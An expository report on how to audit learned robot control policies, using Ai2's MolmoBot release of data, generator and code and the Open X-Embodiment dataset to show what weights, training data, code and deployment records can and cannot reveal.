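# Auditing learned robot control policies, and what open data and code add

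## What a learned robot policy is and what an audit of one needs

A learned robot control policy is a neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Cameras supply images, joint sensors report where the arm is, and a person may add an instruction such as "open the door". The network then outputs motor commands. Engineers collect many recorded examples of a task and adjust the network until its output resembles them, rather than writing rules that connect images to commands. The trained network is stored as a file of numbers called weights, often several billion of them, and nobody can tell by reading them what the robot will do in front of an unfamiliar door.

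This is a problem for anyone who has to vouch for the machine, such as the buyer's safety engineer or an accident investigator. Some developers now publish their training data and code along with the weights, and a few also publish the software that produced the data. How much that helps depends on what a reviewer needs to find out and which published items are relevant.

### Training by imitation

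The raw material is the demonstration, one recorded example of a task. A person produces it by steering the robot, or a scripted planner produces it in simulation. At each step the recording pairs an observation (camera images and joint positions) with the action that the demonstrator took next, and the whole recording carries an instruction in words. Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, trains the network to reproduce those actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as an average over the demonstrations. For $N$ of them it is

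$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\ln p_\theta\big(a_{i,k}\,\big|\,h_{i,k},\,\ell_i\big)$$

where demonstration $i$ has $K_i$ steps and the instruction $\ell_i$, $a_{i,k}$ is the action that the demonstrator took at step $k$, $h_{i,k}$ is everything observed up to that step, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The term $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the demonstrator's actual action, given the instruction and those observations. A step where that probability is 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a step where it is 0.05 adds about 3. Training shifts the weights, over and over, in whatever direction brings the total down. Some policies output continuous movements and minimise the distance to the demonstrated movement instead, with the same aim.

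The loss formula measures how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrations. It doesn't measure whether the door opens or whether a person is standing behind it. Any cue that accompanies the right action, known as a shortcut, can therefore lower the loss as well as the handle itself would. If every door in the recordings had a dark frame a hand's width from the handle, the network could learn to reach for a point beside the frame. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) gives this risk as one reason why most current policies look only at the present moment, since policies trained on long histories can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action.

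Most general-purpose policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build in stages. They start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations, often from many kinds of robot. The last stage is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on demonstrations from the robot that will do the work. Kadam and Parsa call fine-tuning the default. The adopter often does it, and Li and colleagues report that the usual technique is to freeze most of the weights and train a small added set. The adopter's robot then runs a policy that no developer has released or tested.

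Some developers add reinforcement learning after the policy has learned to imitate. *Physical AI* (2026) describes this stage as refining the policy with rewards and safety costs. In one system that Kadam and Parsa review, it more than doubled the robot's throughput on the hardest of its tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. This stage also uses data from the robot's own attempts, which no set of demonstrations includes.

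A policy's training data usually comes from several sources. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a post-training stage of about 10,000 hours that transfers skills from hand-held grippers to robots. This stage mixes web images and text, open-source robot data, labelled gripper recordings and the company's own robot data in the ratio 0.5 : 0.5 : 0.5 : 8.5. A reviewer with only the open-source robot data would have a twentieth of the mixture.

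### Rules that a reviewer can read

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier robots that replayed fixed motions until the 1970s and then, for about thirty years, reacted to their sensors through if-then rules. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, by three Bosch researchers (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), gives an example of how a reviewer could check such a rule. Before a robot tightens a small screw, the software looks up the thread size and the part's material in a table, finds a torque limit of 0.6 newton-metres, and allows only plans that stay below it. A reviewer can find that line of code, compare the limit with the fastener's specification, and check that no path through the program skips the test.

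Safety engineers use the term traceability for this link between a requirement and the part of the design that meets it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, take the idea from aerospace and note that it is difficult to apply to AI because the origin of large datasets is hard to trace and the meaning of weights is hard to interpret. In a learned policy, no line of code contains the 0.6. If the robot tightens gently, it is because the demonstrators did. Wickramarachchi and colleagues criticize many VLAs for offering "limited ways to express and audit what a robot must not do". They propose surrounding the network with explicit rules, but they present only a design and an illustration, without trials on a robot.

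Conventional software can also be too long for any reviewer to read in full. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate of 13 million lines for the software of the Boeing 787. Reviewers can audit such a program because its documentation traces each requirement to the few lines of code that implement it. A learned policy has no such lines, so an audit needs other evidence.

### The questions

An audit checks stated claims about a system against evidence, and is done by someone able to find them false. Raji and colleagues quote the software engineers' standard, which describes "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, plans and procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of an audit, verification, which confirms or refutes a particular claim, and evaluation, which measures a property of the system.

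Suppose an office buys a mobile robot whose supplier claims that it opens the building's pull doors nine times in ten. In the first week the gripper repeatedly closes on air beside a handle. (The case is invented but the difficulty is real: in trials that *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports, a robot grasped the door handle in 4 of 9 attempts and opened the door in 2.) An auditor would want answers to five questions:

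1. What did the developer train the policy on?
2. Did these weights come from those data?
3. How does the policy behave in the setting where the office wants to use it?
4. Why did it miss the handle?
5. What changed between the previous version and this one?

An answer to the first question is of little use without an answer to the second, because a developer could publish one dataset and release weights trained on another. The fifth question matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A yearly audit would not keep up with a robot policy that its owner retrains every month.

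### What each item would reveal about the missed handle

With the weights, a reviewer can run the policy, which is the most direct way to learn how it behaves in this building. To investigate the cause of the miss, the reviewer can also feed the recorded camera images back into the network and alter one thing at a time, such as by brightening the corridor or painting out the handle. If the predicted reach stays the same without the handle in the image, the policy was relying on something other than the handle. The reviewer cannot recover a list of the doors in the training set from the weights.

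*Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) points out that an audit of a policy's weights should also cover the settings that turn their output into motion, such as scaling factors, camera orientation and the way the controller executes a chunk of actions. A gripper that stops three centimetres short may be running sound weights with another robot's scaling file. The paper proposes that every deployment carry a manifest of these settings. Its experiments replayed stored trajectories rather than running a policy live, so they show that a mismatch changes the motion, but not how often a mismatch causes a failure in practice.

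The architecture and the training code show what enters the network and what the developer did with the data. For example, the code might crop the wrist camera's image so tightly that the handle drops out of view for the last ten centimetres. The code can also show how the policy uses action chunks. Most recent policies for robot arms predict a run of future movements at once, and the robot carries them out before it looks again. Sixteen movements at ten per second leave 1.6 seconds without a fresh image, long enough for a base that rolls slightly to spoil a grasp. Code helps explain why a failure happened, and comparing two revisions helps identify what changed. Code alone settles little about behaviour, because the same training procedure can produce vastly different models, as Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues observe in *Auditing AI*.

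A reviewer can answer the first question directly from the training data, and can also measure coverage, meaning how far the demonstrations include the situations the robot will meet. The reviewer might find that every handle in the demonstrations was between 90 and 100 centimetres from the floor, while the office's handles are at 108. That would be a plausible explanation for the missed grasp, but still a hypothesis, because networks trained on the same demonstrations might differ in whether they cope with the extra height. Cen and colleagues make the same point about hiring software, arguing that one dataset can produce either a fair or a discriminatory system, depending on how the developer uses it.

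For policies trained in simulation there may be a generator, the software that builds the scenes, places the objects, scripts the demonstrations and filters out the bad ones. Its settings show the range of scenes it could have produced, of which the dataset is only a sample. They might show, for instance, that handle height varies only within ten centimetres or that lever handles never occur. The reviewer can also use the generator to make doors with handles at 108 centimetres and run the policy on them. If the policy misses those too, the likely cause is gaps in the training data's coverage. If it succeeds in simulation and fails in the corridor, the cause is more likely a difference between the simulator and the real door, such as the friction of the handle, the weight of the door or the reflections on the metal.

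The last item an audit needs is the deployment record. It covers which weights ran on which day and with what settings, who replaced or recalibrated a camera, what the robot attempted, and how each attempt ended. In the office, this record might show that the misses began the morning after a technician remounted the wrist camera, in which case nobody would need to study the training data. No developer can publish the record in advance, because the adopter creates it.

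No single item shows whether the weights came from the data. A reviewer with the data, the code and enough computing power can retrain the policy and check whether the result is similar, although random variation in training means the new weights will seldom match the old ones exactly. Checking a record made at the time of training takes less work. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes open-source software that freezes the list of selected demonstrations before training starts and links the resulting weights to that list, the code revision and the parent policy. The software uses AI models to decide which recordings are fit for training. On 500 robot runs, their decisions agreed with the experts' consensus in 96.4% of cases, and they accepted 2.1% of the 194 runs that the experts had rejected, or about four. With such a record, a reviewer can mostly look up what changed between versions. However,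 the developer keeps the record, so an outsider who doubts the developer would need to retrain the policy to check it.

### Inside and outside, reading and testing

A reviewer's access to these items depends largely on where they work. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, whom it does not hire. Raji and colleagues made the standard case for internal audits, arguing that outsiders usually see only a model's outputs and arrive after release, while employees can examine training data and intermediate models and can still stop a launch. Their procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. For the door robot, scoping would fix which doors and which bystanders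 the robot must cope with. Mapping would identify who built what and begin a list of possible failures, ranked by risk. Artifact collection would gather the items above before testing starts. Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure on two invented clients, a child-abuse screening tool and a smile-triggered photo booth, so the paper offers a reasoned template but no evidence of how well it works under commercial pressure.

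The main objection to developers auditing their own systems is internal pressure. Brundage and colleagues hold that safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early, and that developers are poorly placed to foresee the outside risks of their own systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often see real-world behaviour that controlled tests never produce, so no single party sees everything.

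Robot adopters fit neither description well. The office's safety engineer has inside access to the building, the trials and the deployment record, but not to anything the supplier did. An open release changes the adopter's position more than any other party's, because it gives the adopter's own staff much of the material that Raji and colleagues could assume only the developer's employees would have.

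A reviewer can read a system, which means drawing conclusions from its code, data or weights, or test it, which means running it and counting the results. Testing gives evidence about what the office cares about, and Cen and Alur show how to make it rigorous by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the supplier's claim is true, for example that the robot opens the door nine times in ten, and runs twenty trials. If the robot opens the door only fourteen times, the auditor has grounds to reject the claim, because a result that poor would occur only about 1% of the time if the claim were true. Someone still has to choose where to set the threshold and who bears the burden of proof, which are the kinds of choices courts already make.

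But establishing safety by counting takes many trials. After thirty openings without a miss, the failure rate could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to doors and lighting like those in the trials. Reading can help direct the trials to where failures are likely, such as the handles at 108 centimetres. A small third tradition, formal verification, tries to prove that a policy meets a specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) surveys it. Someone must first write the specification in mathematical form, which is easier for "stay inside this zone" than for "take hold of the handle".

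### Two proposals and what followed

Homanga Bharadhwaj of Carnegie Mellon University suggested early on that robot learning needed its own audits, in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021), a short paper in the 2022 proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning. The paper proposes that people write specifications for safe and acceptable behavior, then test the robot against them while varying the environment and the task in a controlled way. A group of human auditors would watch each run in segments and mark every segment with a tick or a cross. The share of ticks for each task would go on a specification sheet supplied with the robot, so that a buyer can see where to use it and where not to. The sample sheet lists 0.87 for one task and 0.52 for another, with a spread that reflects disagreement among the auditors. The auditors would also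 intervene during training, replacing the robot's reward function whenever they marked a segment with a cross.

Bharadhwaj ran no experiment and said that the scheme was not practical as it stood, since nobody can watch a robot train for days or has a stock of good replacement rewards. The training half also assumes reinforcement learning, and a policy that learns by imitation has no reward to replace. The testing half works unchanged for such a policy because it needs only runs to watch. The door robot's sheet would have ticks for the approach and a cross for the grasp, which is more useful to the office than a success rate alone. It would not show why the grasp failed, because the scheme does not examine the training data or the weights.

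An argument for giving auditors more than query access to learned policies comes from outside robotics. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal signals and fine-tune the system, and there are intermediate levels between the two. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. The paper identifies several problems with relying on queries alone. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so what the audit finds depends on the auditor's guesses about which to try. The auditor cannot examine parts of the system separately. A developer who knows the tests can tune the system to pass them without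 fixing the flaw. Failures found through queries also come with little indication of their cause. White-box methods can search for failures systematically by using the network's gradients to find inputs that break it, and outside-the-box material lets an auditor trace a problem to a dataset or a design decision.

Their evidence comes mostly from language and image models, but the complaints apply at least as well to robots. A chatbot query costs a fraction of a cent, while each query to a door-opening robot takes a minute and requires a door and a person at the emergency stop. Of the five items in the office case, the weights count as white-box access and the other four as outside-the-box access.

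Cen and Alur replied the same year that black-box access is the necessary minimum. They argued that what an auditor observes in the finished system is certainly true of that system, whereas a flaw in the data may not have affected its behaviour. Casper and colleagues' list of defects does not address this argument. Cen and Alur accepted that queries are not always enough and cannot reveal whether a developer followed good practice. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues never proposed to give up testing.

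More recent work has tried to measure how access affects an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as stand-in auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and the depth of their access to the model being audited. For estimating unfairness between two groups, more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, deeper access was decisive. A robot supplier could similarly pass off test results from an easier door as results from a harder one, but this is only an analogy, since the experiments used small classifiers and language models and no robots.

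More material can also make an audit worse. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) gave a language model internal evidence about the system it was auditing. The model relied on that evidence more, but it also misused it more often, and its reports were less well grounded. It could produce plausible reports even when the evidence had been shuffled and so was meaningless. A human reviewer who finds a gap in the handle heights runs a similar risk of accepting it as the explanation without testing it. The reviewer can test it by lowering a handle to 95 centimetres and running the robot again.

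## MolmoBot, a policy released with its data, generator and code

MolmoBot is a family of robot policies that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, trained entirely on simulated demonstrations. Ai2 released the models on 11 March 2026 and said in that day's announcement, *MolmoBot* (2026), that it wanted others to "reproduce, extend, and stress-test" the method. The same day, the trade site AI News (2026) wrote that the open release "permits internal auditing and adaptation".

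Both texts described the training data and the generator as part of the release, but at that point a reviewer could only download the models and read a technical report. Ai2 published the training and evaluation code, the dataset and the generator on 27 March. For the first sixteen days, an internal auditor relying on AI News could have run the policy but would have had little else to examine.

Auditing a policy also differs from reproducing a method. A laboratory succeeds in reproducing the method if its own policy works about as well as the original, whereas an auditor must assess the particular weights that a robot is running.

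### How the generator makes a demonstration

The generator, MolmoBot-Engine, produces demonstrations for the Franka FR3, a single arm on a fixed pedestal, and the Rainbow RB-Y1, which has two arms on a wheeled base. *MolmoBØT* (Deshpande, Guru and colleagues, 2026) describes how the engine builds each demonstration.

Every episode takes place in a house from MolmoSpaces, Ai2's library of simulated interiors. The library has over 230,000 indoor scenes, more than 130,000 objects and over 42 million annotated grasps, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation to skip real-world*. The dataset uses about 94,300 environments, including 16,700 for door-opening demonstrations. The houses keep their original layout and furniture, so a reviewer can list the ones used for any task and open them in the simulator. The office that bought the door robot would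 want to know how many of those houses contain anything like an office corridor.

The generator then inserts the objects that the task needs, taken from two existing collections, iTHOR and Objaverse. A size filter admits only receptacles under 50 cm along each horizontal side and at most 15 cm tall. A reviewer can tell from this rule, without opening a recording, that no demonstration drops anything into an ordinary waste-paper bin.

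The generator also applies domain randomisation, which is random variation meant to prepare the policy for the real world. It changes the lights, surface textures, friction, masses and joint damping, shifts the cameras and the arm's starting position, and adds small errors to the planner's movements. The paper gives some of the ranges. The wrist camera, for example, moves by up to 1.5 cm sideways and rolls by up to 8 degrees. If the technician in the office remounted the wrist camera 3 cm to one side, it is now in a position that the training data never included. The paper gives only "plausible ranges" for friction and mass, and an unspecified N for the maximum number of lights. A reviewer has to get those values from the code or from the settings stored with each episode.

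For the Franka, the generator places three extra cameras freely around the workspace and retries the placement up to 20 times if the task objects or the gripper are out of view. Demonstrations will therefore seldom start with the object hidden from these cameras. If a policy fails whenever something blocks the view, this retry rule is a possible cause.

The generator chooses how to grasp an object from a set of grasps that Ai2 computed in advance. It ranks them by how near they are to the gripper, how far the gripper would have to turn, how vertical they are and how close they come to the object's centre of mass. It discards grasps in which the gripper would hit something, then those that the arm cannot reach, and takes the best one left. The ranking affects how the robot learns to grasp. If it strongly favours grasps from above, most demonstrations will show them. A reviewer can read the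 ranking formula in the code and count how often each gripper angle appears in the data.

A scripted planner then carries out the task in fixed phases. To put an object on a plate, it approaches the object, grasps it, lifts it, moves it above the plate, lowers and releases it, backs away and returns to its starting position. To open a door, it approaches, grasps the handle and pulls along an arc around the hinge. The planner is conventional software that a reviewer can read and rerun. But the policy learned only from the planner's recorded results, and may have learned a shortcut instead of the planner's rules.

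If the grasp fails or the object slips, the planner returns to the first phase and tries again. The generator discards episodes that need more than three retries. Deshpande and colleagues attribute the policies' ability to recover from mistakes to these retries. Since the recordings include a retry count, a reviewer can check how many demonstrations contain a recovery and which objects they involve.

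Each task also has a numerical definition of success. A picked object must rise at least 1 cm and be supported only by the robot. A receptacle must support at least half the weight of the object placed on it and must not have moved more than 10 cm. A door must open to at least 67% of its hinge's range, although Ai2 refers to the "full range of motion" in its announcement.

The dataset keeps only successful runs, so it leaves out whatever the planner could not do. If the planner rarely managed to pick up thin objects lying flat, the dataset would contain few of them, and a reviewer could not tell why from the surviving episodes. The data files include a mask that marks the valid episodes in each package, but this gives at best a partial count of the rejects. The generator is more useful because a reviewer can run it on chosen objects and log every failure.

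The last step is the wording of the instruction. The candidates are category names, dictionary terms and short descriptions written by a language model. CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches a picture, compares each phrase with the target and with the other objects on the same surface. The margin $m_i$ is how much better phrase $i$ matches the target than it matches the others. The generator drops phrases with a margin below 0.03 or a match below 0.1, and chooses among the rest with probability

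$$P(i)=\frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.02$$

A phrase with a margin of 0.10 is about twelve times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 0.05. The filter removes phrases that are ambiguous by CLIP's scores, so the training data are a poor guide to how the robot will respond when someone asks for "the mug" and two are on the table. The training code then inserts the phrase into one of several sentence templates. The paper refers readers to the code for the full list, so until 27 March a reviewer could not have known all the templates used in training.

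### Labels that only a simulator can give

Because the simulator computes the whole scene, the recordings contain exact information that reviewers would have to estimate from video of a real robot: each object's start and goal positions, whether the gripper is holding it, whether it is visible, and where it appears in each camera's image. The recordings also include the planner's current phase.

The office's safety engineer could use these labels to investigate the missed handle. The gripper's recorded position at the end of the grasp phase gives the handle's height. With a short script, the engineer could chart the handle heights in the 99,300 door demonstrations and see whether 108 centimetres falls within their range.

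Ai2's sample code for reading the data is a good starting point for such a script. It fetches one small package at a time, so a reviewer can sample the scenes without downloading the entire dataset. It returns each episode with its scene, its instruction and a frozen copy of the generator's settings. A reviewer can use those settings to produce more episodes of the same kind, but reproducing an episode exactly would also require the same random numbers and the same versions of the simulator and the objects.

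The code lists nine configurations, but the paper's dataset table has eight rows. The ninth has the suffix "ObjectBackfill", which suggests it was added later to the Franka pick-and-place data. A reviewer would want to know whether the released weights were trained on it.

### Three policies and what went into them

Ai2 trained three kinds of policy on these data. The main one, also called MolmoBot, combines Molmo2-4B, an image-and-text model with about four billion weights, with a second network that produces the movements. The second network uses flow matching, which refines random numbers in steps into a sequence of 16 joint positions. The robot carries out eight of them, which takes the Franka about half a second, before the policy receives new images. One version of MolmoBot receives only the current images. A second also receives images from about half a second earlier, and a third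 adds images from a full second earlier.

MolmoBot-Pi0 copies the architecture of π0, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, so that the two policies' training data can be compared. MolmoBot-SPOC is a much smaller network for robots with little computing power. It divides each joint's movements into 256 bins and chooses a bin for each of the next 16 steps.

Training sampled some tasks in the released dataset more heavily than others. Plain picking makes up about half of the Franka episodes but supplied only 20% of the training examples. Tasks that specify a receptacle by colour ("place on the red plate") make up under 2% of the episodes but supplied 15% of the examples. Training ran for 200,000 steps with 1,024 examples per step, or about 205 million examples in total. On average, it used each frame of the colour tasks about four times and each frame of plain picking less than once.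 Within an episode, the training code also triples the share of timesteps that show a retried grasp and doubles the share that show a successful pick or the end of the task.

A reviewer who measured coverage by counting files would therefore misjudge it, but could correct the error using the data mixture, which the paper gives and the code applies. Even from the right mixture, the reviewer can infer little about how a given policy will perform. The main MolmoBot policy and MolmoBot-Pi0 were trained on the same Franka mixture, but in the same real-robot trials they succeeded 79.2% and 46.7% of the time, respectively.

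### Recomputing the headline

The figure of 79.2% comes from tabletop trials in which a robot had to put a named object in or on a named receptacle. For comparison, π0.5, a later policy from Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real demonstrations, scored 39.2%. Ai2 and its partners used three robots in four rooms at two institutions, with ten tasks per room and three attempts at each. The paper lists the result for every task, so anyone can add them up.

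| Room | MolmoBot | π0.5 | MolmoBot's lead, in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 27 of 30 (90%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 19 |
| Kitchen | 21 of 30 (70%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 2 |
| Bedroom | 26 of 30 (87%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 23 |
| Office | 21 of 30 (70%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 4 |
| All | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 47 of 120 (39.2%) | 48 |

The totals are right, but two rooms account for 42 of the 48 trials by which MolmoBot leads. In the bedroom, the objects lay on a bed instead of a table, and π0.5 almost always failed. In the kitchen and the office, the two policies were close. Someone using MolmoBot on ordinary tables should expect a smaller advantage than 79 against 39, and might find none.

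Results for individual tasks are even more uneven. In the kitchen, MolmoBot failed all six trials in which every object was on the table at once, while π0.5 succeeded in four of them. In the cluttered bedroom trials, MolmoBot succeeded six times out of six. Three attempts per task are too few to tell whether the kitchen failures reflect a real weakness with clutter, but a reviewer would test for one.

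Scoring these trials requires judgement. An attempt counted as a success if the object stayed in place for "a reasonable amount of time", and as a failure if the robot first did something unsafe, such as a high-speed collision. Each cell of the results table on the project website, *MolmoB0T*, links to recordings of the attempts, so reviewers can score them again. Such a check would expose generous scoring in most robot papers, and making it possible has some value even if nobody does it.

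The recount also shows that the paper misstates π0.5's score as 31.3% in a later table and two sentences. No whole number of successes in 120 trials produces that figure, since 37 would be 30.8% and 38 would be 31.7%. It matches the average of the rounded scores for the workroom, bedroom and office, so it may be left over from a draft written before the kitchen trials. One of the two sentences presents 31.3% as an average over simulated tasks, but the paper's table gives that average as 20.6%. The error does not affect the headline result, but a reader who quoted the wrong table would overstate MolmoBot's lead by eight points.

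### Two sets of numbers

Ai2 revised the technical report when it released the data, and several figures changed. The total recorded time fell from 5,817 to 5,704 hours. The number of demonstrations fell from 1.8 million, in the earlier text and in AI News, to 1.7 million in the 27 March update and on the project website. This second drop is smaller than it looks, because the rows of the earlier table add up to 1.771 million, and losing a little over 1% of the demonstrations would be enough to change the rounded figure.

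Changes in the simulated tests matter more. π0.5's average score over seven tasks fell from 20.6% in the earlier text to 10.0% on the website, while MolmoBot's fell from 66.4% to 64.1%. MolmoBot's score was about three times π0.5's and is now more than six times as high. Ai2 does not train π0.5, so the most likely explanation is a change in the tests. On one task, placing an object next to another, MolmoBot's score fell from 55.0% to 26.4%. The real-robot results stayed the same.

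The earlier text's figures for the generator's speed are also inconsistent. Deshpande and colleagues report about 1,024 episodes per GPU-hour (an hour's work by one graphics processor) and about 4,500 GPU-hours for the full dataset, which would give 4.6 million episodes. Dividing the number of episodes in the dataset by 4,500 gives about 390 per GPU-hour. The paper's other measure of speed, more than 130 hours of robot experience per hour on 100 GPUs, is consistent with the lower rate.

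Perhaps the higher figure counts all attempts, including those the generator discards. If so, the generator discarded about six in ten attempts, and a reviewer would want to know which ones. Running the generator for an hour on comparable hardware would probably settle the question.

An audit report on MolmoBot should therefore state which version of each item it used. This is easy because code and data platforms give every revision an identifier, called a commit hash. Ai2's sample code instead specifies the "main" revision of the dataset, which is whatever is newest that day, so two reviewers who ran it a month apart could count different data without noticing. Replacing "main" with a commit hash would fix the problem.

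### Whether these data produced these weights

None of these checks shows that the released data produced the released weights. The model card, Ai2's *MolmoBot-DROID* (2026), names Molmo2-4B as the base model and the released dataset as the training data, but this is the developer's own statement and does not specify a revision of the dataset. The models also came out before the data, and the dataset's stated size shrank between the two releases. Ai2 may have trained on some demonstrations that it later removed, or it may only have counted differently. Neither would imply wrongdoing, but the card does not include enough information to tell which happened.

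A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes it. By comparing hashes, the office can confirm that its robot runs exactly the file that Ai2 published, but it can't learn how Ai2 made the file.

The most direct test is to retrain the policy. The version that scored 79.2% was trained for 200,000 steps on single images and another 50,000 on pairs of images, or 256 million examples in all. The paper does not report the computing time. A standard rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a small piece of text or image), gives an estimate of about 7,000 GPU-hours. This assumes two cameras and GPUs of the type used for data generation, running at 40% of their top speed. A regulator or a large manufacturer could afford that, but the office's safety engineer probably could not.

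Even if Ai2's account is accurate, the new weights would not match the published ones exactly. The reviewer would have to compare the two policies' behaviour instead and decide how similar it must be. Deshpande and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their paper doesn't show how much the results can differ between training runs that follow the same procedure.

The trials also add uncertainty. If two policies both had a true success rate of 79% and each got 120 real-robot trials, their measured scores would still differ by more than ten percentage points about one time in twenty. Simulation is better for this comparison. With 1,000 simulated episodes each and a success rate of 92%, that ten-point threshold would drop to between two and three points.

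A close match would show that simulated data are enough to reach this level of performance, which is the scientific claim. It would not prove where the published weights came from. Ai2 states that no MolmoBot policy was trained on any real-robot data, but a developer who had secretly added some might get much the same scores. The history of those weights would matter in an accident investigation, but it hardly matters for the scientific claim.

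Replaying only part of the training would take less compute. If a developer saves intermediate weights and the exact order of the examples, a reviewer can start from one saved point, train to the next and compare the results. A developer who gave a false account of the training would then need a whole series of weights consistent with it. MolmoBot's training has one natural starting point for such a check, because the two-image version starts from the finished single-image version. A reviewer with both sets of weights could rerun just the last 50,000 steps. A list of demonstrations frozen before training, like the one the RoboLineage software keeps, would also help.

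Another approach is to look for signs of a dataset in a policy's behaviour. *ORL-AUDITOR*, which Du, Chen and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2024, describes an early method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from recorded steps that each carry a numerical reward. The auditor first trains a network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. The auditor then trains several "shadow" policies on the dataset, each from a different random start. Finally, the auditor gives the suspect policy situations from the dataset, and the critic scores the policy's chosen actions. If the scores fall within the spread of the shadow policies' scores, the auditor concludes that the suspect policy learned from the dataset.

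The method was right more than 95% of the time across several algorithms and tasks, with false alarms in under 2.88% of cases. With nine shadow policies, its accuracy still exceeded 90%. A developer could partly evade detection by adding strong noise to the policy's actions, but the noise also made the policy perform worse, especially on complex tasks.

For MolmoBot, training nine shadow policies would mean nine full retrainings, when a single one would already be informative. Imitation learning does not need rewards, so the reviewer would also have to construct them, perhaps from the success labels. Du and colleagues designed the test for a dataset owner who suspects someone of copying the data. A positive result suggests that the policy learned from these data, but it does not rule out that the policy also learned from other data, which would be a MolmoBot reviewer's main concern. The test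 would also probably not distinguish two releases of the dataset that differ by 1 or 2%.

### The parts that Ai2 did not train on robot data

MolmoBot is built on Molmo2-4B, which had already learned from images and text before Ai2 trained it on robot demonstrations. The Robot Report wrote that Ai2 has published the datasets for the Molmo2 models, including detailed descriptions of more than 100,000 videos. The Molmo2 models build on existing language models, but the four-billion-weight version that MolmoBot uses isn't built on Olmo, Ai2's fully open language model. The seven-billion-weight version is. A reviewer can therefore read what Ai2 added in the Molmo2 stage, but can't trace the underlying language model's training in full, as they could with Olmo.

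The image encoder, SigLIP2, was also pretrained, and Ai2 kept it frozen while training MolmoBot, so the simulated demonstrations did not change how it turns an image into numbers. If it produces nearly the same numbers for a steel door with a steel handle as for the bare door, the rest of the network will have difficulty locating the handle, and the cause is not in MolmoBot's data. The reviewer can use the weights to test for this by comparing the encoder's output for photographs with and without the handle.

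Adaptation, the second half of AI News's claim, is already happening. *MolmoBot-Pi0 DROID*, a model on Hugging Face, is MolmoBot-Pi0 trained further on a filtered selection of real-robot recordings. Its card lists the starting model, the data and the configuration. Licences may restrict some adaptations. The main model has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the card for Ai2's *MolmoBot-SPOC-RBY1Rigid* lists its licence only as "other". The adapted model learned from both simulated and real data, and Ai2's release documents only the training on simulated data.

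## Faults that outsiders found in the Open X-Embodiment robot data

Many general-purpose robot policies learned from recordings of real robots. No program generated these recordings, so outsiders have no generator settings to inspect and must look for faults in the recordings themselves. They have done this with Open X-Embodiment, a pool of demonstrations that 21 institutions assembled in 2023.

For *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one file format. The pool holds over a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, from single arms to four-legged machines. The datasets had not been planned together, and each had its own rooms, cameras and tasks. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledged some of this unevenness at the time. Camera positions varied substantially between datasets, and because they had not aligned the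 robots' coordinate frames, the same action numbers could move two robots in very different ways.

Developers soon trained policies on the pooled data. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a vision-language-action model (VLA) with seven billion weights, trained on 970,000 of the demonstrations. Its weights and training code are also public, so outsiders can examine the policy as well as the recordings.

### Sub-datasets that hardly overlap

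Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, asked why policies trained on so much data perform poorly in new settings. They examined 27 of the sub-datasets, a selection that several developers had used for training.

They took the first camera image of each demonstration, since later frames change little, and used two pretrained image networks to turn it into a list of numbers scaled to length one. Similar scenes then lie close together. The diversity of a sub-dataset $D$ is

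$$S_{\text{diversity}}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v\sim D}\big[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pairs of images $u$ and $v$, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images were identical, the score would be 1. With $t=20$, the value in the main comparison, a sub-dataset whose images all lay at a squared distance of 0.05 from each other would score about 2.7, and at a squared distance of 0.5 it would score about 22,000.

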